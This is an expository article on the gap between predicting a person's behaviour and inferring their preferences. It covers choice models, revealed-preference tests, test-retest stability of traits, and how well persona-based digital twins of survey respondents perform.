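# Learning Predictive Models of Individual People, and the Limits of Inferring Preferences from Behaviour

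## Predicting what a person will do and knowing what the person wants

An AI assistant that deals with the same person for months builds up a record of the person's requests, purchases, bookings and corrections. Behaviour prediction means using this record to forecast what the person will do or answer next, without explaining why. Preference inference means using it to work out what the person wants. A system can forecast someone's behaviour very well and still be wrong about their preferences. People often confuse the two because anyone who knows what a friend wants can usually guess what the friend will do.

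### A year of hotel bookings

Suppose an assistant books travel for a woman who makes forty business trips in a year. For each trip, the assistant shows her a list of hotels, and she picks the cheapest. Within a few weeks, the simple rule "she will take the cheapest" predicts every booking correctly.

The assistant then draws the natural but false conclusion that a low price matters more to her than location, quiet or breakfast. Her employer won't pay above a fixed price per night, and in the cities she visits only the cheapest hotel on the list is under that limit. With her own money she would happily pay more for a quiet room near the centre. When she asks the assistant in December to arrange a family holiday, it books a cheap hotel beside a motorway.

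*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) uses its title as the name for any task whose real goal is to infer a mental state that the behavioural data do not measure directly. Its example is a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders accordingly. The owner has a weakness for crisps and used to manage it by buying small bags. The pantry registers that the crisps always disappear and orders bigger bags, then more of them. It was meant to learn the owner's preferences, but it "merely learns what you will eat". More data alone would improve the forecast of eating without showing how eating relates to wanting, just as forty more trips under the same employer would only make the travel assistant's mistaken inference more confident. The pantry differs from the hotel case in that the distortion comes from the owner's own lack of self-control rather than from somebody else's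 rule.

The pantry is fictional, but Kleinberg et al. also describe a real audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues (2022). Facebook's Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, it ranked Black friends' posts lower for white users and white friends' posts lower for Black users. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. The pattern held after the auditors controlled for how much the content interested the user. Yet when asked directly, users said they valued posts from both groups about equally. Kleinberg et al. attribute the pattern to automatic scrolling. Facebook's ranking of suggested new friends, where people choose more deliberately, showed no such pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version. That explanation is plausible, but the survey answers may also be unreliable, because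 few people would tell a researcher that they want to see fewer posts from their Black friends.

### From wants to choices

Inferring what a person wants from their choices requires an assumption about how wants produce choices. The usual set-up combines a reward function with a choice model. The reward function, which economists call utility, scores outcomes or actions by how much the person wants them. The choice model is the assumption about how those scores turn into actions, including any errors and biases. In the hotel case, the assistant used the wrong choice model because it assumed that she picked whatever she liked best from the list.

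The most common choice model is the softmax rule, under which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, u(a) is its utility, and the sum runs over every option b, including a. The parameter β measures consistency. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the option with the highest utility.

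Suppose a traveller is choosing between a quiet hotel with utility 1.386 and a noisy one with utility 0. If β = 1, the traveller chooses the quiet hotel with probability 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, because exp(1.386) is about 4 and exp(0) is 1. With the same utilities, the probability is 67% if β = 0.5 and 94% if β = 2.

So a system that knew this traveller's exact utilities and β would still mispredict about one booking in five. Neither knowing what someone wants nor forecasting their behaviour well guarantees the other.

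Economists explain the apparent randomness in people's choices by factors that the observer can't see. In the derivation that Rawat and Rust (2026) give in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, each option has a utility that the observer can model plus a "shock" that only the chooser knows about, such as a headache or a colleague's tip about one of the hotels. The person takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail), the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule exactly, and β is the inverse of the shocks' spread. Many machine-learning researchers instead suppose that the person gains something from varying the choice, and they reach the same formula. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that under matching assumptions no one can distinguish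 the two accounts using a record of situations and actions.

An assistant would behave differently depending on which account it used. If hidden reasons explain the one booking in five that goes to the noisy hotel, those bookings were good ones and the assistant should allow for them. If those bookings are mistakes, which is a third way to read the same formula, the assistant should discreetly steer her to the quiet hotel every time.

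An 80% choice probability is also ambiguous. It can mean that one traveller takes the quiet hotel on eight nights out of ten, or that eight travellers in ten always take it and two never do. Economists first used the rule mostly for crowds, where the forecast of the total is the same in either case. An assistant with one client needs to know which is true, because that client might take the quiet hotel on most nights, always or never.

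So far each booking has stood alone. Often one choice changes what is possible later, and the standard description of such a sequence is a Markov decision process. It consists of:

- the states a person can be in (the city, the date, the loyalty points collected so far);
- the actions available in each state;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken;
- a reward for each action in each state;
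- a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Suppose the traveller is one stay short of a free night at a hotel chain. Tonight the chain's room is worth 4 to her and a rival's room is worth 5, so she should choose the rival if only tonight's comfort matters. But staying at the chain also earns her a free night next month, worth 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chain's total is 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7, against 5 for the rival, if everything afterwards is the same. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, these totals give her about an 85% chance of choosing the chain. An observer who looked at each night separately would wrongly conclude that she prefers the chain's rooms.

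Predicting behaviour requires only the policy, while inferring preferences requires the reward function behind it. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists distinguish reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour, from structural models, which try to recover the preferences and beliefs that generate it. Machine-learning researchers make the same distinction between imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning.

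### Where the idea of reading wants from choices comes from

The economist Paul Samuelson started this line of work in 1938 with what became the theory of revealed preference. He wanted to rid economics of unobservable mental quantities, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and proposed to define preference in terms of choice. Most economists now treat a preference as a ranking in the person's mind instead, though philosophers still argue over whether the economists' concept is the everyday one.

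The mistake in the hotel case is hard to state under Samuelson's definition, because the traveller did choose the cheapest hotel forty times. A strict follower of Samuelson could still say that the assistant wrongly predicted what she would choose from a different list, where she was free to take any hotel. The distinction between predicting what people will do and inferring what they want therefore does not depend on a view about what goes on in their heads.

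If choices reveal preferences, we should be able to check whether a set of choices reveals coherent ones. The economist S. N. Afriat supplied a test, first in a 1964 discussion paper, *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, and then in a 1967 journal article. The test uses a list of purchases and the prices at the time of each. If someone buys bundle A when bundle B costs no more, they have revealed a preference for A over B, and such comparisons can form chains. The purchases pass if they satisfy the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, which requires that if a chain leads from A to B, the person never bought B when A was strictly cheaper.

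In March a hotel night costs 100 and a dinner 50, and a traveller buys four nights and two dinners for 500. In April the prices swap, and she buys two nights and four dinners, again for 500. In each month, the other month's bundle would have cost only 400. She has revealed that she prefers each bundle to the other, so no utility function that increases with nights and dinners can explain her choices.

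Afriat's theorem says that the converse holds as well. If the purchases contain no such circle, there exists a continuous, increasing utility function with diminishing returns under which every purchase was the best the person could afford. The proof even supplies a recipe. A computer looks for a utility level U and a positive value of money λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases i and j

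Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ)

where x is the bundle and p the prices. In words, bundle i may beat bundle j by no more than its extra cost at j's prices, converted into utility at j's value of money. These are linear inequalities, so checking them is routine.

A pass establishes that some utility function fits, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that many different functions may fit the same finite record. If the traveller's two purchases were reversed, so that each month she bought more of whatever was cheaper and spent 400, her record would pass. One function that fits this record is nights multiplied by dinners. Another is the smaller of two sums, 100 × nights + 50 × dinners and 50 × nights + 100 × dinners. Her purchases give no reason to believe one function over the other, yet the two can rank a new pair of options differently. Between seven nights without dinner and two nights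 with two dinners, the first function ranks the short stay higher (4 against 0) and the second ranks the long one higher (350 against 300).

The test can also be very easy to pass. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, examine what share of all the ways to spend given budgets would satisfy the axiom. In their example with two budgets and two goods, about 82% do. Adding a third good raises the share to about 95%. For a fixed number of purchases, and under mild conditions on prices, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. This happens because a circle requires at least one purchase tilted heavily towards particular goods, and when there are many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread it thinly over all of them. Someone who shopped at random would usually pass. So even if a year of one person's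 spending on flights, rooms, meals and taxis passes, an assistant may not learn much about her from that result.

Afriat's test also treats any single contradiction as a failure, and real people contradict themselves. Daniel McFadden addressed this by building randomness into the theory, which produced the random utility model behind the softmax rule. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) set out the model as a working paper, and the published version, usually dated 1973, became the standard reference. The model's first big trial was BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, while it was still under construction. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, fitted a choice model to the trips they already made, and forecast how many would use a kind of transport that was new to the area. According to McFadden's account in Access Magazine, the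 model predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, the official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%.

The forecast is a famous success, but McFadden adds that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus once the trains ran, yet its total was still right. A planner who had used it to decide how many car parks and feeder buses the stations needed would probably have provided too few. Even a forecast about something new can therefore be accurate when the model is partly wrong about what people want.

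Computer scientists took up the problem later and for a different purpose. They wanted machines to do tasks for which nobody could write down a good reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They found that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy, a problem they called degeneracy and one that Afriat's test shares.

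### When a forecast is enough

An assistant can do much of its work without knowing why a person makes the choices she does. If a traveller flies to Lyon every second Tuesday and is likely to book the cheapest room, the assistant can have a list of rooms ready on Monday with the cheapest at the top. A forecast like this works well when the new situation resembles those in which her past choices were recorded.

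Acting for the traveller in a new situation is different, and economists face the same difficulty with new policies. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has hardly varied, so past behaviour contains little direct evidence of what Danes would do if it fell. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what car owners want from the choices they made under the high tax, then simulated other rates. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results are only as reliable as the estimated preferences. If the tax had varied over the years, a summary of behaviour might have answered some of these questions. Similarly, an assistant that had seen the employer's cap lifted for a few months would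 have noticed the traveller changing hotels.

Ng and Russell considered the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. That is the reason to infer preferences at all, because someone who knows that the traveller wants quiet and a central location can choose for her in a city she has never visited, on a kind of trip she has never taken. But a mistaken reward function also carries over to new situations. An assistant that had learned only that she takes the cheapest hotel on business trips would have had no basis for choosing when she requested a family holiday, and might have asked her what she wanted. The assistant that had concluded she cares about price booked the motorway hotel without asking.

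## How stable people are, and the ceiling this sets on prediction

An assistant can learn from a traveller's past bookings only if something about her stays the same until the next one. The simplest check is test-retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again later. When the answers are scores rather than yes or no, researchers usually report the correlation between the two rounds. A correlation of 1 means everyone keeps their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means the first round doesn't help predict the second.

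### Traits, states and the intraclass correlation

A trait is the part of a person's behaviour that is stable across situations, and a state is the part that varies with the situation. Suppose observers rate how talkative a person is, from 0 to 10, on many occasions. If she averages 7 but scores 3 in Monday's budget meeting, her trait is 7 and her state in that meeting accounts for the 4-point difference.

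The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of all variation in a measure that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

Suppose people's averages have a variance of 1.35, and each person's scores vary around their own average with a variance of 3.65. The total variance is 5, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1.35 / 5 = 0.27. The other 73% of the variance includes both real changes in behaviour and observers' mistakes, which the ICC alone can't separate.

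A low ICC limits how much a system gains from knowing a particular person's average behaviour rather than the average across people. The behaviour may still be easy to predict. For example, almost every driver stops at red lights, and the rare lapses happen mostly by chance, so the ICC is close to zero, but a prediction that a given driver will stop is nearly always right.

### How well a trait can predict a single act

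Imagine a system that knows everyone's trait exactly but knows nothing about the situation. Write a single act as Y = T + S, where T is the trait and S is everything else, which averages zero for each person. The system's best forecast is T, and the correlation between forecast and act is

corr(Y, T) = Var(T) / (σ(Y) σ(T)) = σ(T) / σ(Y) = √ICC

where σ is the standard deviation. With an ICC of 0.27, perfect knowledge of the trait explains 27% of the variance of a single act, and the correlation is √0.27, or about 0.52. In the talkativeness example, a forecaster who gave everyone the same score would typically miss by 2.24 points. Knowing every trait perfectly would reduce that to 1.91, an improvement of about 15%.

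Averages are much easier to predict than single acts. For the mean of k acts in varied situations, the ICC in the formula becomes k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). Averaging 25 acts raises it from 0.27 to 0.90 and raises the ceiling on the correlation from 0.52 to 0.95. So an assistant might predict poorly how talkative the traveller will be at tonight's dinner but predict well how talkative she will be on average over the next month.

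The other way past the ceiling is to take the situation into account. If everyone goes quiet in budget meetings, a system with access to her calendar can lower its forecast for Monday. But if the pattern is specific to her, the system also needs a record of how she behaved in earlier budget meetings.

### Why test-retest agreement is a yardstick and not an upper bound

Researchers who build digital twins (language models that use data about a real person to answer as that person would) often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own test-retest agreement. This is sensible because nobody should expect a model to reproduce answers that the person doesn't repeat, but the resulting score can exceed 100%.

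The traveller who picks the quiet hotel on 80% of nights, at random, makes the same choice on any two nights with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A system that always forecasts "quiet" is right on 80% of nights, so it predicts her better than her own earlier choice does, because that choice is a single noisy sample and the system has averaged out the noise. The same is true of correlations. If people don't change and their errors are independent, the retest correlation of a single act equals the ICC, which is 0.27 in the example, while a model given the trait can reach a correlation of at most 0.52.

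Memory and time also distort retest measures of stability. People who remember their first answer and repeat it look more stable than they are, and if people changed their minds between rounds, their answers look noisier than they were on either day.

### The person-situation debate

In the 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed studies of the same people in different situations. The correlation between people's behaviour in one situation and their behaviour in another seldom exceeded about 0.30. Many psychologists took this as an attack on the idea of personality. Defenders of traits replied that researchers should not correlate single acts, because these depend so much on the circumstances of the moment.

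Experience sampling, in which people report on their behaviour at many moments of ordinary life, partly supported both sides. Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001) reported three such studies, each lasting two to three weeks. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every major personality trait, yet people's averages and the amount each person varied were almost perfectly stable. Fleeson therefore described a trait as a whole distribution of states, so an extravert still has quiet hours, but less often than other people. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) puts the intraclass correlations in Fleeson's work at typically 0.20 to 0.40, which implies a ceiling of 0.45 to 0.63 on the correlation between a trait and a single act.

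Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed in 1995 that much of the variation in a person's behaviour across situations follows a stable pattern of the form "if this situation, then this behaviour". They and their colleagues had observed children at a summer camp. One child might turn aggressive when an adult gave a warning, and another when a peer approached in a friendly way. The two could be equally aggressive overall, and each child's pattern tended to recur during the summer.

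If-then patterns matter for prediction because the ICC doesn't count them as stable. Consider what two travellers spend per night:

| | Business trip | Family holiday |
|---|---|---|
| First traveller | 80 | 160 |
| Second traveller | 160 | 80 |

Both average 120, so the ICC is zero, and a system that used only their averages would be off by 40 every time. If each person repeats their pattern on every trip, a system that had recorded the patterns would predict every value exactly. The √ICC ceiling therefore applies to trait models, and people may be stable in ways that their traits don't capture.

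### What 5,001 Reddit posts show

Harry and colleagues measured how much of the variation in people's writing reflects trait and how much reflects state. Their dataset, Chameleon, contains three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's posts taken from different subreddits (forums on one topic), such as r/personalfinance and r/SuicideWatch. They processed every post with two programs: SEANCE, which counts words from emotional and social word lists, and LangExtract, which uses the language model GPT-4o to pick out psychological patterns. GPT-4o then filled in standard questionnaires as if it were the post's author, once from each program's output, which produced scores on 26 scales, including neuroticism and appetite for gambling. The average ICC was 0.26 with SEANCE and 0.28 with LangExtract, so 72–74% of the variation was between posts by the same person.

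Harry and colleagues give three reasons this isn't just noise: the ICCs are nearly the same on all 26 scales, they are nearly the same for both programs, and posts in particular subreddits differ in the expected directions.

The first two reasons fail because noise could produce the same uniformity. Suppose the scores were random numbers with variance v. Users' averages over three posts would still differ, with a variance of v/3. An analyst who mistook this for stable differences between people would compute an ICC of (v/3) / (v/3 + v) = 0.25, on every scale and with any program. The published ICCs of the individual scales run from 0.25 to 0.31. Harry and colleagues mention that their method inflates the differences between people, and conclude that the true share within persons may be even higher than 74%. But the inflation also removes the evidence against noise. Harry and Feng (2026),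 in *Personas Are Not People*, later corrected for the inflation on the five main personality traits and got an average ICC of 0.013.

The two programs also disagree about individual posts. Their scores on any one scale correlate at only 0.06 on average, so if SEANCE scores one post as more neurotic than another, LangExtract is only slightly more likely than chance to rank them the same way. Harry and colleagues answer that a post's whole 26-score profile correlates at 0.71 between programs. That is weak evidence that the programs agree about individual posts, because some scales run high for nearly everyone (kindness to friends) and others run low (gambling). Two programs that gave every post the same typical profile would agree very well without detecting anything about its author.

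The third reason is somewhat persuasive. All five predictions about subreddits held with both programs, including that posts about personal finance express more concern with security and achievement, so the scores contain some signal. But the size of that signal depends on the program. The coefficient for achievement was 0.15 with SEANCE and 0.65 with LangExtract. A difference between the average scores of two forums also doesn't show how much of the remaining variation is real.

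The 74% therefore doesn't measure how changeable people are, and neither does the corrected figure of nearly 99%, because measurement error inflates it. Fleeson's range of ICCs is a better guide.

### How stable are attitudes to risk and delay?

Personality is some way from preference. Closer to what an assistant needs is whether people keep the same attitude to risk, or the same willingness to wait for a larger reward. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, and 109 of them repeated the measures six months later. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures from 579,114 people. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between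 people that isn't random error. The two columns are different quantities, but they rank the tasks last:

| Kind of measure | Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about willingness to take risks | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reports of risky habits, such as smoking | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Tasks, such as choosing between lotteries | 0.46 | 0.25 |

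What people say about themselves is more stable than what they do in laboratory tasks, though economists have traditionally trusted the tasks most because the choices in them involve real money. Questionnaires and tasks also barely agree, with an average correlation of 0.06 in the Basel and Berlin sample. When Frey and colleagues corrected for unreliable measurement, the correlations rose, but the gap between questionnaires and tasks remained.

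Tasks that measure self-control have a similar problem. Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2017) studied 37 cognitive tasks alongside questionnaires in *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*. In the full article two years later, they concluded that the questionnaires were reliable and most task scores weren't. One cause is that the tasks make people behave alike. In the Stroop task, for example, nearly everyone is slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour, so the task is poor at telling people apart even though it demonstrates the effect very well.

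Choices about delay are more stable. The usual test offers a smaller sum now or a larger one later. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites retest correlations of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year, from work by Kirby and colleagues. Stability also depends on how the question is asked. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, 97 people answered two versions of such a test twice. The correlation between rounds was 0.66 when they selected a length of time and 0.41 when they selected an amount of money.

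A stable measure isn't necessarily useful. Arfer and Luhmann (2017), in *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, found decent retest reliability over a month among 181 online participants, but the tests failed to predict the everyday behaviour they are supposed to explain. An assistant could estimate such a score accurately, and get a similar result a month later, without being able to predict whether its user will stick to a savings plan.

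### Can a fixed description capture how someone responds to a situation?

Many systems store what they know about a person as a persona, a written profile that a language model acts out. In November 2026 Harry and Feng argued that no fixed persona can reproduce what is specific to a person's response to context, "no matter how detailed the personas". Their argument has four premises:

1. Take a person's response in some context and remove both the person's average and the context's average. Part of what remains is typical of people of the same general type, such as those who distrust institutions. The rest, Δ, is specific to this person in this context.
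2. A fixed-persona system produces its output from the persona, the context and random noise, and from nothing else.
3. The persona contains no information about Δ beyond the person's type and demographics.
4. The fact that the person is in this context contains no such information either.

Under a few technical independence conditions, the simulated response therefore has zero covariance with Δ. A larger model wouldn't help, because the information isn't in its input.

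The deduction is valid, but premise 3 fails for a persona that lists if-then patterns. If the two travellers in the earlier table share an age, profession and general type, removing the averages leaves −40 and +40 for the first and the reverse for the second, all of which is Δ. A persona for the first traveller could read "spends 80 a night on business trips and 160 on family holidays". This text never changes, so premise 2 still holds, yet a system that reads it reproduces her spending exactly. Harry and Feng concede that a persona built from someone's own responses across contexts would break the assumption. Their result applies to personas made of demographics and average traits, so "no matter how detailed" is too strong.

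They also allow for premises 3 and 4 being only roughly true, and prove that

|Cov| ≤ 4M² √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2)

where M is the largest size that either the simulated remainder or Δ can have, and ε₁ and ε₂ measure the information about Δ that leaks through the persona and the context. This bound is loose. Two quantities that never exceed M in size can't have a covariance above M² anyway, so the bound excludes nothing once the total leak reaches an eighth of a nat, or about 0.18 bits. The answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries a whole bit. A single informative sentence about how the traveller behaves on holiday could be enough.

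Harry and Feng propose a "person-in-context" design instead. It stores a person's stable attributes and a set of identities, such as employee and parent, and uses a rule to select which identity is active in each context. But the stored set and the rule don't change, so premise 2 is also true of this design. The real difference between systems is whether the stored information covers how the person responds in different contexts.

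In their experiments, ordinary personas made the simulated people too consistent. When the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played the Reddit users from fixed personas, 91% of the variation lay between people, far above Fleeson's 20–40% for real people. The new design brought this down to 29%. On the person-specific part, which the proof is about, the correlation with the real users was 0.026 for fixed personas and 0.004 for the new design, both below the roughly 0.04 that the test could reliably detect. Chameleon's scores are so noisy that even a perfect simulation would have had a low correlation.

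A second test used a published survey in which 829 Black American adults rated advertisements for a clinical trial. The task was to predict the direction of six effects describing how trust in the health system changed people's reactions to one advertisement. Fixed personas got five of the six right, but none after Harry and Feng added one sentence naming the advertisement's theme. The new design got two right, and guessing would average three. The five correct directions are therefore weak evidence that fixed personas capture how trust works.

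### Preferences that people construct when asked

A list of if-then patterns records what someone does without settling whether one set of wants lies behind it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave a famous reason for doubt in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, so it is worth $3.95 on average.
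- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, so it is worth $3.94 on average.

Participants first chose one bet from each pair. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or poor experimental design explained these reversals, but the reversals persisted in their own experiments, published in 1979, even when real money was at stake.

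The usual explanation is that people who choose look mostly at the chance of winning, while people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust far enough downwards. On this view, people often have no ready-made ranking and construct one in response to the question. An assistant that asked the traveller which of two hotels she preferred might get the opposite ranking from one that asked what she would pay for each. Because reversals are so regular, a system could learn to predict both answers even though there would be no single ranking behind them.

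Frey and colleagues suggest that results from different risk tasks correlate so weakly because each task presents its options differently and so prompts people to construct a different preference. But they also found that a general factor, which summarises what the various measures have in common, was stable over six months, with a retest correlation of 0.85. This factor accounted for variation in questionnaires and real habits, but for hardly any of the variation in the tasks.

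Questionnaire answers are unlikely to be stable only because people have a fixed self-image that has little to do with their behaviour. Frey and colleagues point to research on impulsivity, where self-reports correlate at about 0.5 with reports from people who know the person, compared with about 0.1 for tasks. Still, the general factor accounts for only about 19% of the variation in the 39 measures, so a system that measured it perfectly would capture something stable about a person but could only roughly predict any particular choice.

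People seem to have some broad, lasting attitudes but work out many specific preferences on the spot. An assistant can reasonably remember that a traveller dislikes risk, but it has less reason to treat the price she once named for a sea view as a lasting fact about her.

Habits are sometimes more stable than either, but a stable habit doesn't always reflect what a person wants. In the data that Bagaïni and colleagues pooled, reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour. They caution that these reports reflect opportunity and addiction as well as appetite for risk. A smoker who tries to quit every January is easy to predict for the rest of the year, but her purchases alone would suggest that she wants to keep smoking.

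## How well digital twins predict particular people

Researchers usually test whether a system can predict a particular person by building a digital twin from an interview or a long questionnaire, then asking the twin and the person the same new questions. Two large tests seem to contradict each other, mostly because the teams asked different questions and scored the answers differently. In one, twins predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In the other, twins built from over 500 of each person's answers were hardly more accurate than twins given only demographic facts such as age and income.

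### Twins built from two-hour interviews

The first test is in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, each of whom talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer asked about life history, work, health, money and politics, using a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

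To get a twin's answer, the researchers put the person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. A GSS prediction counted as correct only if it matched the exact option the person picked.

In a revised version of November 2026, Park and colleagues replaced the language model GPT-4o with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. They also built twins from people's answers to other survey questions, and removed 27 GSS questions that nearly duplicated questions in the interview. On the remaining 150 questions they got these results:

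| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 46% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 47% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 65% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on other people | 75.2% | 77% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

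The last column shows how much of the gap between the demographic twins' score and people's own test-retest agreement each method closes. For interviews plus survey answers, the figure is (72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4), or 65%.

Predictions from the five demographic facts (age, sex, race, party and ideology) are only about one percentage point more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer. A short paragraph in which people described themselves as they would to a stranger did no better, at 59.7%. The two-hour interview adds nine points to the demographic score. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the interview's full length, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript.

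Part of the interview twins' advantage comes from looking up answers in the transcript. For 200 participants, the researchers had Opus 5.5 check whether each transcript contained the answer to each GSS question. On average, a transcript stated 10.5% of the person's answers outright and stated or implied 41.4%. One participant mentioned having "been on disability for about 17 years", which settles whether they have a supervisor at work. The transcripts stated or implied only 26% of answers about political attitudes. When a transcript neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, the interview twins still beat the demographic twins by about five points.

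The fine-tuned model needs other participants' answers to the same questions as well as information about the person. It is a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 69.0% before the researchers trained it on those answers. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a much older method, reached 72.6% from survey answers and demographic facts without any interview, about the same as the best twin without fine-tuning. But the trees also had to learn from about 840 other people's answers to each question, while that twin needed none. With 200 people's answers per question, the trees scored 69.8%, roughly level with the interview twins. So the main advantage of a twin is that it can answer a question nobody has asked before.

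The table compares the twins' predictions with answers people gave in the same round as the interview and the surveys, but an assistant has to predict what someone will say or do later. Against answers from two weeks later, the twins with interviews and survey answers scored 70.7% and the demographic twins 60.3%, so the share of the gap closed falls from 65% to 54%. Some of what the survey answers captured was apparently temporary, such as a mood or a particular reading of the answer options.

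Outside researchers can't easily repeat the interview part of this work, because the team hasn't released the transcripts publicly. Three of the team have since founded a company that develops simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### How the 85% was computed

The well-known 85% figure comes from the 2024 version, which used GPT-4o and all 177 questions. The interview twins matched 68.85% of people's answers, and people matched 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is the ratio of the first number to the second. The twins got about three in ten answers wrong, which is more than a headline about 85% accuracy suggests.

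The ratio also makes weak methods look good. With the 2026 figures, always giving the most common answer, regardless of the person, would score 75% (59.3 / 79.5), and random guessing would score 44%. Overlap between the interview and the survey also raised the GPT-4o twins' score slightly, as it drops to 83% without the 27 near-duplicate questions. Opus 5.5 raises the score to 88% with interviews alone and to 92% with interviews and survey answers.

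This improvement is weak evidence that newer models understand individuals better. Between GPT-4o and Opus 5.5, the interview twins' accuracy rose from 65.6% to 69.4%, but the demographic twins improved just as much, from 56.2% to 60.4%. The interview added about nine points with either model. The newer model is better at guessing what Americans of a given age and party think, but it gains no more accuracy from a two-hour interview with one of them. The two models had somewhat different prompts, so the comparison is imperfect.

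### Choices with money at stake

The economic games come closest to the behaviour an assistant has to predict, because the participants' choices affected a cash bonus. In the dictator game, a person divides $5 between themselves and another participant. In the trust game, one player sends some of $3 to another, the amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. In the public goods game, four people can contribute to a pot that doubles and is then shared equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but the pair does best if both cooperate.

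Park and colleagues put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average miss, so lower is better:

| Basis of the prediction | Average miss |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| The average choice in each game | 0.28 |
| Five demographic facts | 0.27 |
| Interview | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The person's own choices two weeks apart | 0.21 |

Predictions based on the interview and hundreds of survey answers were no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The fine-tuned model had a smaller error, 0.24, but only because it predicted the same well-chosen answer for nearly everyone.

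One reason is that people said little in their interviews that was relevant to the games. None of them said how they would play, and Opus 5.5 found grounds to infer this in only 5.5% of cases. Without such grounds, the twins stayed close to the language model's default. Given no information about a person, the model sent half the money in the trust game and contributed half in the public goods game. Twins given interviews and survey answers sent 52% and contributed 56%, while the real participants sent 68% and contributed 74%.

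Another possible reason, according to Park and colleagues, is that interviews capture the values people express but not how people act on them when money or reputation is involved. That would be a problem for an assistant that learns mainly from conversation. But people may be more predictable when they book hotels or buy groceries, because they do these things much more often than they divide $5 with a stranger.

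### Twins tested on entirely new questions

The other test uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues published in 2025. Over 2,000 Americans spent an average of 145 minutes answering more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, economic preferences, thinking skills and willingness to buy products. The first twins built from this dataset answered questions held back from the model with 72% accuracy, or 88% of people's agreement with their own earlier answers when asked again. But the team did not compare them with twins built only from demographic facts, so it was unclear how much the other answers had contributed.

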